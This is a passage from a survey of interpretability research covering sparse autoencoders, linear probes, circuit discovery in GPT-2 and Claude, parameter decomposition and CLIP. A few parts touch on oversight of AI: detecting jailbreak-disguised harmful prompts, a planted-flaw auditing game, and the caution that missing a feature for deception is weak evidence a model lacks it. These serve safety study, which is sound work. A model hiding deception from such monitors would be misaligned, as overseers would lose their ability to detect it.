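averaged over a huge number of activations. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which puts a price of λ on each unit of feature strength. Charging for the number of active features would be more direct, but that number changes in jumps and gives gradient descent nothing to follow. Each direction has a fixed length of 1, because otherwise training could lower the penalty by halving all the strengths and doubling all the directions.

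Suppose, with invented numbers, that the activations have two dimensions and the dictionary has three features. The encoder's weights equal the directions, b is zero and x is (1.2, 1.6):

| Feature | Direction | Direction · x | Threshold c | Strength z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical text | (1, 0) | 1.2 | −1.6 | 0 |
| The word "the" | (0, 1) | 1.6 | −1.6 | 0 |
| "The" in mathematical text | (0.6, 0.8) | 2.0 | −0.1 | 1.9 |

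The decoder returns 1.9 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.14, 1.52), so the squared error is 0.01. If λ is 0.2, the penalty is 0.38 and the loss is 0.39. The first two features could rebuild x exactly with strengths of 1.2 and 1.6, but the penalty, and therefore the loss, would be 0.56. The sparsity penalty thus favours one specific feature over two general ones.

The penalty also makes the strength slightly too low. A strength of 2 would rebuild x perfectly, but the loss would be 0.40. OpenAI's *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* avoids this shrinkage by replacing the penalty with a top-k rule, which keeps the k largest totals and sets the rest to zero. With k = 1 and no thresholds, the autoencoder in the example keeps the total of 2.0 and rebuilds x exactly. The rule also lets researchers choose the number of active features directly instead of searching for a suitable λ.

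### From 512 neurons to GPT-4

Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, trained autoencoders mainly on the residual streams of two small Pythia models. They scored the interpretability of 150 features per method, using the procedure OpenAI had applied to GPT-2's neurons. The autoencoders' features scored higher on average than the residual stream's coordinates, random directions and two standard statistical decompositions. The coordinates were a weak baseline because they have no special meaning in the residual stream, but the statistical methods were a fairer comparison. The autoencoders' advantage shrank in later layers and almost vanished in the last.

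Individual scores varied a lot. Of the first five features in one dictionary, a feature for the letter W scored 0.55, one for legal terms scored 0.19, and one that supposedly detected actions scored −0.11.

Bricken and colleagues decomposed the 512 MLP neurons of a one-layer transformer into 4,096 features, using 8 billion activations. One feature responded to Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active and 98% of those on which it was strongly active. The neuron that correlated best with this feature responded to a mixture of languages, so a study of single neurons would have missed the feature. Removing it made the model worse at predicting Arabic text.

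The team's earlier work on readable neurons was flawed because it relied on the examples that activated them most strongly. This time, one of the researchers scored examples from the whole range of activations, without knowing whether he was looking at a neuron or a feature. The team considered a score above 8 "quite interpretable". The median feature scored 12, while the median neuron scored 0, which meant that he couldn't form a hypothesis. In another test, Anthropic's Claude used written explanations to guess which tokens a feature or neuron makes more likely. It was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, against 50% by chance. This is better evidence than the readability scores alone, because the autoencoder was trained without information about effects on the model's output.

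In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million features on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and together they accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the activations. But 65% of the features in the largest dictionary were dead, meaning that they did not respond to anything in a sample of 10 million tokens. Amodei later wrote that Anthropic had found over 30 million features in this model, but about 12 million of them were alive.

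One feature responded to mistakes in computer code. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, the researchers tested it as follows:

- It responded to the misspelt variable "rihgt" in Python, C and Scheme, but not to the same misspelling in an English sentence. It also responded to division by zero.
- When they set it to three times its maximum on correct code, the model invented an error message.
- When they set it to a large negative value on faulty code, the model gave the output that the code would have produced without the fault.

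In the best-known experiment, researchers set a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge to ten times its normal maximum, and the model then described itself as the bridge. Interventions like this are good evidence that the features affect the model in the way their labels suggest. They are weaker evidence about what the features do in normal operation, because the features never reach such values on their own.

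The OpenAI team trained a dictionary of 16 million features on GPT-4, of which only 7% were dead. They then ran GPT-4 with the autoencoder's reconstructions in place of the original activations. The autoencoder preserved 98.2% of performance by a common measure, which compares the damage with that of setting the activations to zero. This measure is lenient, because zeroing the residual stream damages a model so badly that even a poor reconstruction scores well. The team preferred another measure, on which GPT-4 with the autoencoder predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. What GPT-4 gained from the other 90% was largely in the part of the activations that the dictionary failed to capture.

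### Are these the model's own features?

The features a sparse autoencoder finds depend on the size of its dictionary. In Claude 3 Sonnet, one feature for San Francisco in the smallest dictionary split into two in the next and eleven in the largest. Bricken and colleagues had already seen this in their tiny model, where one large dictionary contained over a hundred features for the word "the" in different contexts, and called it feature splitting. They conjectured that an unlimited dictionary would return the true features and that smaller ones summarize them. Splitting would then be harmless, but nobody has found the dictionary size at which it stops.

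Feature absorption is a more serious problem. In the small dictionary above, the general feature for mathematical text stays inactive on "the" in such text, because the more specific feature also represents the mathematical content, with a smaller sparsity penalty. Anyone using the general feature to detect mathematical text would miss every "the". Barez and colleagues give the example of a feature for words that start with S that stays inactive on "short", which has its own feature. Similarly, the Arabic feature did not activate on several instances of the prefix "al-", where another Arabic feature was active instead. Absorption comes from the sparsity objective, so more training data won't necessarily remove it.

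Even with the size fixed, the features an autoencoder learns depend on chance. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. With about 131,000 features on one layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features appeared across runs. Top-k autoencoders were less consistent than those with the older penalty, though they usually reconstruct activations better. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating a dictionary as a useful way to divide up the activations, not as a list of the features the model truly uses.

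Bricken and colleagues had reported a more encouraging result. They trained a second transformer from a different random start and found an Arabic feature whose activations correlated 0.91 with those of the Arabic feature in the first. The two findings are compatible. According to Barez and colleagues, common features with a clear meaning tend to recur between runs, while rare and context-specific ones vary. Safety researchers are often looking for the rare ones.

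Because the true features of a language model are unknown, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested autoencoders on artificial data built from known features. The autoencoders recovered only 9% of these features, though artificial data may be harder or easier for them than real activations.

Sparse autoencoders may also share a problem with the saliency maps that looked the same for trained and untrained image networks. In 2025 Thomas Heap and colleagues trained autoencoders on transformers with random weights and found that automatic scoring rated their features about as interpretable as those of trained models. Bricken and colleagues had earlier tried something similar by shuffling their model's weights. Many of the resulting features responded to a single token, such as "file", and the researchers could make little sense of the rest. A feature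 that detects one token is easy to explain, so an automatic score may rate it highly even though it reveals nothing the model has learned. Heap's result casts doubt on the scores, which many claims of progress had relied on. It casts less doubt on the features, because random weights can't explain their effects on a trained model's output.

### The contest with linear probes

Saphra and Wiegreffe class sparse autoencoders as a kind of probe and argue that the old criticisms of probing apply to them too. Ordinary linear probes are also the obvious method to compare them with. If a sparse autoencoder isolates a model's real concepts, a detector built from one or two of its features should work at least as well as a linear probe.

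Google DeepMind tested this on an important task, detecting prompts with harmful intent. In April 2024 its interpretability team's two main goals both concerned sparse autoencoders, and Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) released Gemma Scope, a free collection of them covering every layer of two Gemma 2 models. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025), a group that included some of the same people, used these autoencoders for the detection task. They trained detectors on about 4,000 prompts, some disguised with jailbreaks (tricks for getting round a model's safeguards), and tested them on prompts from other sources with jailbreaks that the training set did not contain. They expected the autoencoders to perform best on this test, because a detector built from a few clean concepts should be less likely to learn accidental patterns.

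The linear probe scored above 0.999 on the new prompts, on a scale where 1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is guessing. The best single feature could not fit the training data. Combinations of about 20 features fitted it, but did noticeably worse than the probe on the new prompts. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed about half the gap.

To test whether the autoencoder was losing information, Smith and colleagues trained linear probes on its reconstructions. On the new prompts, these probes scored 0.04 to 0.05 lower than probes trained on the original activations, so the reconstructions had lost some information the probes needed. The features may have done badly because harmful intent is not a simple combination of the model's concepts, or because the autoencoder learned those concepts poorly. This test can't determine which.

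Other comparisons gave similar results. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested autoencoder features on many probing tasks, including some chosen to be difficult. The features performed best on some datasets, but adding them to a set of ordinary methods did not reliably improve the best available result. AxBench, a 2025 benchmark by Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues, compared ways of steering a model towards a topic. Asking for the topic in the prompt worked better than changing autoencoder features. However, a team at Anthropic found that features had a slight advantage in detecting misuse related to biology. The team had taken each feature's highest value anywhere in the prompt, and Kantamneni's team found that probes with an attention component could usually match that benefit.

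Smith and colleagues decided to give research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority because they thought a real breakthrough would have produced clear wins by then. The few wins they knew of mostly involved simple concepts or contrived tasks. They also thought the field had invested too much in the method. They did not consider their own experiment enough on its own to justify the decision. Their case for lowering the priority is reasonable for detection, where a linear probe works better and takes less compute.

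### Finding what nobody has labelled

A probe needs labelled examples, so it can find only what somebody has thought to look for. *Position* (2025) defends sparse autoencoders on this basis. The negative results come from tasks such as detection and steering, where the researcher knows the concept at the start. The aim of discovery is to find unknown concepts, such as an unsuspected trait that biases a model's decisions.

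The autoencoder did help Smith and colleagues find a flaw in their data during their failed experiment. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks. Only the harmless set contained questions, so a probe could have scored well by checking the punctuation. They corrected the data before training the detectors, so the winning linear probe also benefited from the autoencoder.

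But using autoencoders for discovery also has to be compared with baselines. Kantamneni's team found similar faults in datasets without an autoencoder, by training a linear probe and reading the text that activated it most strongly. Amodei describes a larger test in which researchers planted a flaw in a model and asked other teams to find it. Several teams succeeded, and some made good use of interpretability tools. This shows that such tools can help in an investigation, but not how often the teams would have failed without them.

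The distinction between known and unknown concepts answers much of the criticism. A feature that appears in only one training run can still give a researcher a valuable lead, which other methods can then confirm. But the distinction doesn't justify concluding that a model lacks a concept because no feature for it was found. Claude 3 Sonnet could name every London borough, but the largest dictionary had features for only about 60% of them. Templeton and colleagues estimated that a dictionary would need about a billion living features to include one for something mentioned once in a billion tokens. Failing to find a feature for some kind of deception is therefore poor evidence that the model lacks it. This matters for Anthropic's goal, which according to Amodei is for interpretability to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027.

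By 2026 researchers used sparse autoencoders routinely but claimed less for them. Barez and colleagues describe them as a standard tool, advise researchers to report how far features vary between runs, and suggest probes or other supervised methods when the concept is already known. Google DeepMind continued to work on them after changing its priorities, releasing Gemma Scope 2 for its Gemma 3 models later in 2025. Anthropic still used dictionary features in its 2026 study of attention heads, but its Jacobian lens, from the same year, reads the residual stream without a learned dictionary. For MLP layers, Barez and colleagues recommend transcoders, a variant that learns to imitate the layer's computation rather than just reconstruct its activations.

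## Can circuits be traced in large language models?

A dictionary of features doesn't show how the features work together. The Distill team studied this in InceptionV1 by reading the weights between neurons. Those weights are the same for every image, so a circuit found this way applied to all of them. In a language model, attention makes the connections between tokens depend on the text. Researchers therefore usually choose a task, intervene on the model's components and keep the ones that matter for the task, or they draw a new circuit diagram for each prompt. They then have to show separately that the result holds for other inputs.

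### How GPT-2 decides who gets the drink

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the correct answer is the indirect object, "Mary". Across 100,000 such sentences, the model scored the correct name above the other name 99.3% of the time, and the correct name's score was 3.56 higher on average.

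A simple way to solve the task is to list the names, discard any that occurs twice, and output the one left. To find the heads that do this, Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the prediction with path patching, a form of activation patching that replaces only the signal that travels from one head to a chosen destination without passing through other heads. They took the replacement signal from a sentence with the same structure but three unrelated names. If the replacement greatly reduced the average lead of 3.56, the connection mattered, and they next looked for the heads that fed into it.

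They ended up with 26 of the model's 144 heads, in seven groups:

| Group | Where the heads attend | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | From "went" to the first "John" | Record that "John" came just before |
| Duplicate-token heads | From the second "John" to the first | Signal that the name is a repeat, and where it first occurred |
| Induction heads | From the second "John" to "went" | Send the same signal by another route |
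| S-inhibition heads (S for subject) | From the last word to the second "John" | Steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name movers | From the last word to "Mary" | Copy "Mary" into the prediction |
| Negative name movers | From the last word to "Mary" | Lower the score of "Mary" |
| Backup name movers | Varies | Take over if the name movers are missing |

The induction heads unexpectedly helped the model avoid a name instead of repeating it. They mainly passed on a position in the text, not the name itself. Changing that position in the output of the induction and duplicate-token heads did at least 88% as much damage as patching the S-inhibition heads, while changing only the name did less than 8% as much.

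To check whether the 26 heads were enough, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every other head with its average over sentences with unrelated names. The circuit kept 87% of the model's lead for the right name, a property they called faithfulness. But a faithful circuit can still lack important parts. Suppose a model has two identical mechanisms, either of which can do the task. A circuit containing only one of them looks perfect until someone removes that mechanism from both the circuit and the full model. The circuit then fails, but the model doesn't. Wang and colleagues therefore also tested completeness, which requires the difference

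|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

to stay small for every set K of heads in the circuit. F is the average lead for the right name, C is the circuit and M is the model.

The difference was small for random sets of heads and for whole groups of heads. But when a program chose heads one at a time to maximize the difference, it reached 3.09, nearly the model's entire lead, so the circuit failed the hardest version of the test. The circuit passed a third test, minimality, which checks whether each head matters once some other set of heads is gone. Removing each head changed the lead by at least 1% of its original size.

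Backup heads are one reason completeness is hard to achieve. When Wang and colleagues removed all the name movers, the lead fell by only 5%, because other heads took over their function. A simpler circuit without the backup and negative heads was more faithful than the 26-head circuit, with a gap of 0.1 from the full model's score instead of 0.46. But it did much worse on completeness when they removed random sets or whole groups of heads, so faithfulness alone would have favoured the worse explanation.

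The circuit also led to a correct prediction. If the model discards repeated names, an extra sentence that mentions Mary again should confuse it. With that sentence added, the model preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, compared with 0.4% when the extra sentence mentioned John instead. Wang and colleagues admitted that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit. They also didn't study the MLP layers, although the model can't do the task without the MLP layers after the first.

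### Letting a program do the search

Arthur Conmy, who had worked on the indirect-object circuit, and several others automated the search in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023). Their program, ACDC, treats a model as a graph of heads and MLP layers, with a connection wherever one reads another's output. Working backwards from the model's output, it replaces the signal on each connection with the signal from an altered prompt. If the model's predictions change by less than a set threshold, the program deletes the connection. The remaining connections form the circuit. ACDC recovered most of the circuits that researchers had found by hand.

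As *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) notes, ACDC needs a separate run of the model for every connection, and even GPT-2 small has tens of thousands. Attribution patching avoids this by using gradients, as saliency maps do, but on internal activations instead of pixels or words. Let a be an activation on the original prompt, a′ its value on the altered prompt, and L a measure of the output, such as the difference between two names' scores. Treating L as a straight line near a gives the first-order estimate

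L(a′) − L(a) ≈ (a′ − a) · ∂L/∂a

If a is (1, 2), a′ is (0, 3) and the gradient is (2, 0.5), the estimated effect of patching is (−1 × 2) + (1 × 0.5) = −1.5. A connection's score is the change in the earlier component's output multiplied by the gradient at the later component's input. Two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to score every connection. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) found in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* that this estimate recovered known circuits better on average than ACDC and other earlier methods.

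Like a saliency map, the estimate misses effects wherever the output has levelled off. Averaging the gradient between the two values, as integrated gradients do, reduces the problem. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a method of this kind had the best average result on MIB, a benchmark for circuit discovery. Researchers can also check important estimates by doing the patching itself. But these methods only find the components, and someone still has to work out what each one does.

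### A replacement model made of features

Heads and MLP layers are coarse units because each does many unrelated jobs. Features are finer, but those found by sparse autoencoders are hard to connect across an MLP layer, because the effect of a feature before the layer on one after it depends on thousands of neurons and on whatever else is active. A transcoder avoids this problem by predicting the layer's output from a few active features, so researchers can study those features instead of the neurons.

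Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the output of that MLP layer and all later ones:

z_ℓ = JumpReLU(E_ℓ x_ℓ)

ŷ_ℓ = D_1→ℓ z_1 + D_2→ℓ z_2 + … + D_ℓ→ℓ z_ℓ

Here x_ℓ is the residual stream at layer ℓ, z_ℓ lists the strengths of that layer's features, and ŷ_ℓ is the predicted output of that layer's MLP. E and D are the encoder and decoder weights. JumpReLU sets inputs below a threshold to zero and leaves the rest unchanged.

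To explain one output on one prompt, the researchers make an attribution graph:

1. They run the original model and record its attention patterns and the divisors used in normalisation.
2. They replace the MLP layers with the transcoder, hold the recorded quantities fixed, and add back whatever the transcoder got wrong at each layer and token. These corrections appear in the graph as error nodes.
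3. They calculate how much each active feature contributes to each later feature and to the output.
4. They remove the nodes and connections with little influence. This typically cuts the number of nodes to a tenth and the share of behaviour explained by about 20%.
5. They label the remaining features and group similar ones by hand.
6. They change the strength of a group in the original model and check whether the effects match the graph.

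In step 3, a contribution is the earlier feature's strength multiplied by the virtual weight between the two features. If the strength is 2 and the virtual weight is 0.5, the contribution is 1. If the later feature is on another token, and the only route is a head that copies the vector unchanged with an attention weight of 0.6, the contribution drops to 0.6. Because attention weights change with the text, each graph describes a single prompt.

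### From Dallas to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, using a transcoder with 30 million features. One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The model could have memorised this answer, or it could have first identified Texas and then recalled its capital.

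The graph showed both a two-step route and a shortcut. In the two-step route, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, while features for the word "capital" activated features that make the model name a capital. The Texas features and the capital-naming features together promoted "Austin". The shortcut bypassed the Texas features.

To test the graph, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed groups of features in Haiku itself. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected the ones for naming a capital, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the features for naming a capital made it give answers that weren't capitals. They then ran the prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" to find the features for California. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones on the original prompt, the model answered "Sacramento".

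This is good evidence that the model can use the state as an intermediate step, because the researchers changed only the state and got the matching capital. But the tests are less precise than the graphs. They usually change several features at once, sometimes to well beyond their normal strengths, and Ameisen and colleagues typically try several ranges of layers and report the one with the largest effect.

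Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their published examples from these successes. They say that even in those examples, the graph captures only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues have since released a free library that lets other researchers make such graphs, described in *Circuit-Tracer* (2025).

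### Where the replacement model falls short

Without the error corrections, the replacement model often gives a different answer from the original model. Ameisen and colleagues found that, with their largest transcoder for an 18-layer model, the replacement predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. They left out prompts on which the original was wrong or more than 80% confident, so the figure would probably be higher on easy text. For Haiku, the reconstruction error was 21.7%, with an average of 235 active features per token. The corrections make the output match exactly by construction, so the match is not evidence that the explanation is right.

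Error nodes sometimes make a behaviour impossible to trace. Haiku refused a malware request written in scrambled spelling, but nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace what had triggered the refusal. The graphs also take attention patterns as given. For a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph showed the model copying the letter B from the correct option but not how it had recognised that the option was correct. Kamath and colleagues' later work on attention scores partly fills this gap.

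A transcoder might also compute a layer's output differently from the way the model does. On a prompt about Copenhagen, single-layer transcoders showed a chain of Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing one another over several layers. The cross-layer transcoder reduced this chain to a few features in layer 1. The resulting graph is easier to read, but it misrepresents the computation if the model builds up the signal layer by layer.

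Ameisen and colleagues checked for such differences by making the same change in the original and the replacement model. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means they point in the same direction. The differences grew considerably over further layers. A graph is therefore more reliable for nearby steps than for long chains. Barez and colleagues still list the fidelity of such proxies as an open problem in their 2026 survey.

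Some of the transcoder's weights are the same for every prompt, so in principle one could read its circuits as the Distill team did. But millions of features share the residual stream, and many have large weights between them even though they are never active together. Ameisen and colleagues got readable results by looking only at features that were active on sums of two numbers below 100. For 36 + 59, some features tracked the approximate size of the answer and others its last digit. When the researchers suppressed the features for numbers ending in 6, Haiku answered 98 instead of 95. Most connections among the addition features made sense, but the method worked because the researchers could examine all 10,000 possible sums, whereas no one can list every request that a model should refuse.

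### Back to the weights

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained models whose circuits can be traced without a replacement model. After each training step on Python code, they set all but the largest weights to zero, leaving about one in a thousand nonzero in the sparsest models. They looked for the smallest circuit that could do each of 20 simple coding tasks. These circuits were about a sixteenth the size of those in an ordinary dense model that predicted text equally well.

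One circuit closes a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. An early MLP layer produces two signals, one that marks any opening quote and one that is positive for double quotes and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the opening quote and copies the second, which determines the closing mark. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections.

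Another circuit tracks how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over the whole text. Gao and colleagues realised that a very long list would dilute this average, and long lists did make the model close nested lists incorrectly. The same lists also caused similar errors in dense models of similar ability. Predicting an unexpected failure is stronger evidence for an account of a circuit than reproducing behaviour the researchers already knew about.

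But these sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues think sparse models are unlikely ever to reach the frontier. The team also chose its three detailed examples because they seemed simple, and each took about a day's work. To study an existing dense model, the team trained a sparse one alongside it, with learned "bridges" between the two models' activations. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and passed the change across a bridge, the dense model became much more likely to write a single quotation mark. They describe these results as preliminary. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that many of the weights remaining in sparse models could be explained one by one, far more than in dense models.

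Parameter decomposition starts from an existing model instead. If training writes mechanisms into the weights, *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) argues, the weights are a natural place to look for them. The method splits each weight matrix into a sum of simple parts:

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + …

*Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) explains that each part reads its input along the direction v and writes the result along u. If v is (1, 0) and u is (0, 2), the input (3, 1) produces 3 × (0, 2) = (0, 6). The method trains the parts so that only a few are necessary on any given input. Its first version required too much computation and was too sensitive to its settings for anything but very small models. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) made the method more practical by removing random combinations of supposedly unnecessary parts during training.

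The model should give nearly the same output whichever of these unnecessary parts are removed. Without that requirement, the method could create a separate part for every training text just to reproduce the model's answer to it, resulting in a lookup table that explains nothing about the model.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* applied a stricter version to a language model with 67 million parameters, training against the most damaging combinations of removals it could find. This produced about 10,000 usable parts, with an average of 205 needed per token. When the researchers kept the needed parts and wholly or partly removed the rest, the model predicted about as well as it had after 8 to 27% of its training, depending on the removal method. With all the parts in use, it predicted about as well as it had after 82% of its training.

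The parts were also less independent than the method is designed to make them. The researchers measured how far removing supposedly unnecessary parts could shift the model's predictions, on a scale where 0 means no change. A short search for the worst combination gave 0.83, but a search 16 times longer gave 40.2, so some combinations of these parts matter a great deal. The researchers don't consider complete robustness necessary, but they can't yet say how much is enough. They did change which emoticons the model predicted by editing a single part, a small demonstration of what working directly with weights could make possible.

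### Does a task have one circuit?

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) revisited the indirect-object task in GPT-2. They found one circuit that could perform the task, then searched for a second while penalizing reuse of the first circuit's connections. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections, with only 96 in common. Each had perfect accuracy when every connection outside it was set to zero. Removing either one from the full model reduced accuracy to about 46%, so both also seemed necessary. They also found a circuit with only three connections, but good circuits still existed when any one of the three was excluded.

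They conclude that researchers should stop presenting a circuit as *the* mechanism for a task. That seems right, but the experiment doesn't show that GPT-2 normally uses all these circuits. Setting most of a model to zero puts it in a state that doesn't occur in normal use, and with more than 30,000 connections available, the search could find a combination that worked in that state. Wang and colleagues had avoided using zeros partly because the results were noisy.

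Bayat Makou and colleagues argue that circuits can look different and still do the same computation. They ran ACDC 75 times on five Pythia models that had to copy a token from earlier in a sequence, using common tokens in some runs and rare ones in others. The circuits differed, but those found with one kind of token mostly worked on the other kinds too. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99% of their performance. The same tests can detect a difference when there is one, because they did so in small models that the researchers had trained to use two separate rules.

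Other task variants seem to involve different mechanisms. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compared 136 pairs of variants of four tasks. The variants changed the syntax, for example, or added a third person to the indirect-object sentence. A circuit found on one variant often failed on the other. A difference in structure alone therefore doesn't show that two circuits work differently, so researchers need to run each circuit on the other's inputs.

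*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found that the consistency and specificity of circuits also depend on their level of detail. Circuits made of whole components were similar across examples of a task, but also across unrelated tasks, because they contained largely the same MLP layers. Circuits made of neurons were specific to a task but varied between examples. Many researchers also describe a circuit as a set of selected connections but test it with all the outgoing connections of its components. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that this could raise accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. They recommend testing only the selected connections, repeating the search and keeping the connections that appear in most runs.

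*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (November 2026) tested every subset of the small groups of neurons that a typical study would report as a circuit, using pretrained models from three families. Alternative circuits were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high. Removing neurons by setting them to zero led to completely different conclusions about the same neurons than replacing their values with those from other inputs, so a claim that a neuron is necessary means little unless the researcher says how they removed it.

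## What did language-model methods teach about image models?

By 2024, researchers had autoencoders, lenses and patching methods that the Distill team lacked when it studied InceptionV1. Some used these tools on InceptionV1, and others used them on newer transformer image models, where most of the tools work with few changes.

### Curve detectors that single neurons had hidden

In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Liv Gorton trained sparse autoencoders on the five early layers that the Distill team had surveyed neuron by neuron. The dictionaries were two to eight times as wide as the activations they decomposed. Gorton then repeated the 2020 test with drawn curves of many orientations and radii. Some features closely matched the known curve neurons. Others filled several gaps in the family of curve detectors by responding to orientations that no single neuron covered.

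The autoencoders also split some neurons that respond to more than one thing. One neuron that responds to curves in two orientations split mainly into three features, two that each respond to one orientation and one that still responds to both. Gorton suspected that the third feature was a failure of the autoencoder, and trained two more autoencoders with stronger sparsity penalties. As the penalty rose, the double-curve feature weakened and the single-curve features grew stronger. This supports the suspicion, but it also shows that the features an autoencoder finds depend partly on the sparsity penalty the researcher chooses.

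The main results of 2020 still hold. The curve neurons do detect curves, and nothing in the new work contradicts the handwritten circuit. But the catalogue was incomplete even for the best-studied neurons in the network. Olah's team understood most of the early neurons, and Gorton's examples show why that does not necessarily mean understanding most of what the early layers represent. One early neuron that the team could not categorise contributes to features for brightness gradients, colour contrast and fine stripes.

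Gorton called the paper a very early report and offered examples rather than a systematic count. One of its assumptions also proved wrong. InceptionV1 splits many layers into parallel branches with grids of different sizes, and Gorton had trained on only one branch of each of the two deepest layers studied to save computation. In a later autoencoder covering all the branches of the layer with the curve detectors, even the most concentrated feature had only about 80% of its positive weight on the branch Gorton had used, so a dictionary for one branch misses features. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) continued this work and proposed automatic labelling to study the whole network.

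### An image as a sequence of patches

Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues introduced the vision transformer in 2020. It cuts a picture into square patches and treats each patch as a token. For example, a picture of 224 × 224 pixels contains 7 × 7 = 49 patches of 32 × 32 pixels. A matrix turns the pixels of each patch into one vector, and the model adds a second vector that marks the patch's position. It also adds a class token, which corresponds to no part of the picture. Attention and MLP layers then update a residual stream for each of the 50 tokens, and a classifier uses only the class token's final vector.

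Researchers can study attention heads in a vision transformer and split its output among components, as they do with a language model. An important difference is that an image patch can usually draw on any other patch, whereas a token in a typical language model can draw only on earlier tokens.

### Splitting CLIP's output by head and patch

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, learned to match pictures with their captions. One network turns a picture into a vector, another does the same for text, and training brings the vectors of matching pairs close together. To classify a picture, CLIP compares it with sentences such as "An image of a Chihuahua" and picks the closest.

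Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, used the shared space to put words to the parts of the image network. Following Elhage and colleagues, they wrote the picture's vector as a sum with one term for each patch i, layer l and head h:

c(i, l, h) = P α W_OV z

Here z is the patch's vector before the layer, α is the class token's attention to that patch, W_OV is the head's copying matrix, and P maps the result into the space shared with text. The sum also has terms for the MLP layers and the class token's starting vector. Because each term lies in the shared space, its dot product with a sentence's vector measures how far it moves the picture towards that sentence. Suppose a picture has only two patches and the model two heads, and the sentence is "Photo taken in Paris, France". With invented numbers, the contributions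 might be:

| | Colour head | Location head | Both heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch of sky | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Patch of the Eiffel Tower | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Both patches | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.8 |

The last column gives a heat map of the picture, and the last row measures each head's contribution.

Only the last four attention layers had much direct effect on the output. When Gandelsman and colleagues replaced the direct contributions of all the MLP layers with their averages, the accuracy of a large version of CLIP fell only from 75.3% to 74.1%. Like direct logit attribution, this test does not measure indirect effects, so the MLP layers may still be essential to the later heads.

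To label the heads, the researchers used a pool of 3,498 image descriptions, most of them written by ChatGPT. For each head, a program picked the description whose direction explained the most variation in the head's output, removed that direction and repeated the search. Some heads had a clear theme, but many did not. One head's descriptions concerned shapes, such as "A semicircular arch" and "An isosceles triangle", while other heads' descriptions concerned colours, textures, letters or the number of objects. The model still reached 72.8% accuracy when the researchers kept only the directions of 60 descriptions for each of the 64 late heads and replaced everything else with averages.

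The labels helped correct a known fault. The Waterbirds dataset pastes water birds and land birds onto backgrounds of water or land, and models often misclassify water birds on land. Gandelsman and colleagues removed the direct contributions of the heads they had labelled as location heads. In the large model, accuracy on the worst group rose from 47.7% to 72.9%. Removing ten random heads raised it to 57.7% in the best of five attempts, so the labels account for much, but not all, of the gain. In an even larger model, worst-group accuracy rose only from 37.2% to 43.3%.

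The heat maps also outlined objects better than older methods did. On 4,276 pictures with hand-drawn outlines, they classified 75.2% of pixels correctly as object or background, compared with 70.3% for GradCAM, 60.6% for attention rollout and 52.8% for layer-wise relevance propagation. This accuracy in locating objects does not show that the maps are more faithful, since a model may also use the background, as it does on Waterbirds.

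### Reading the patches layer by layer

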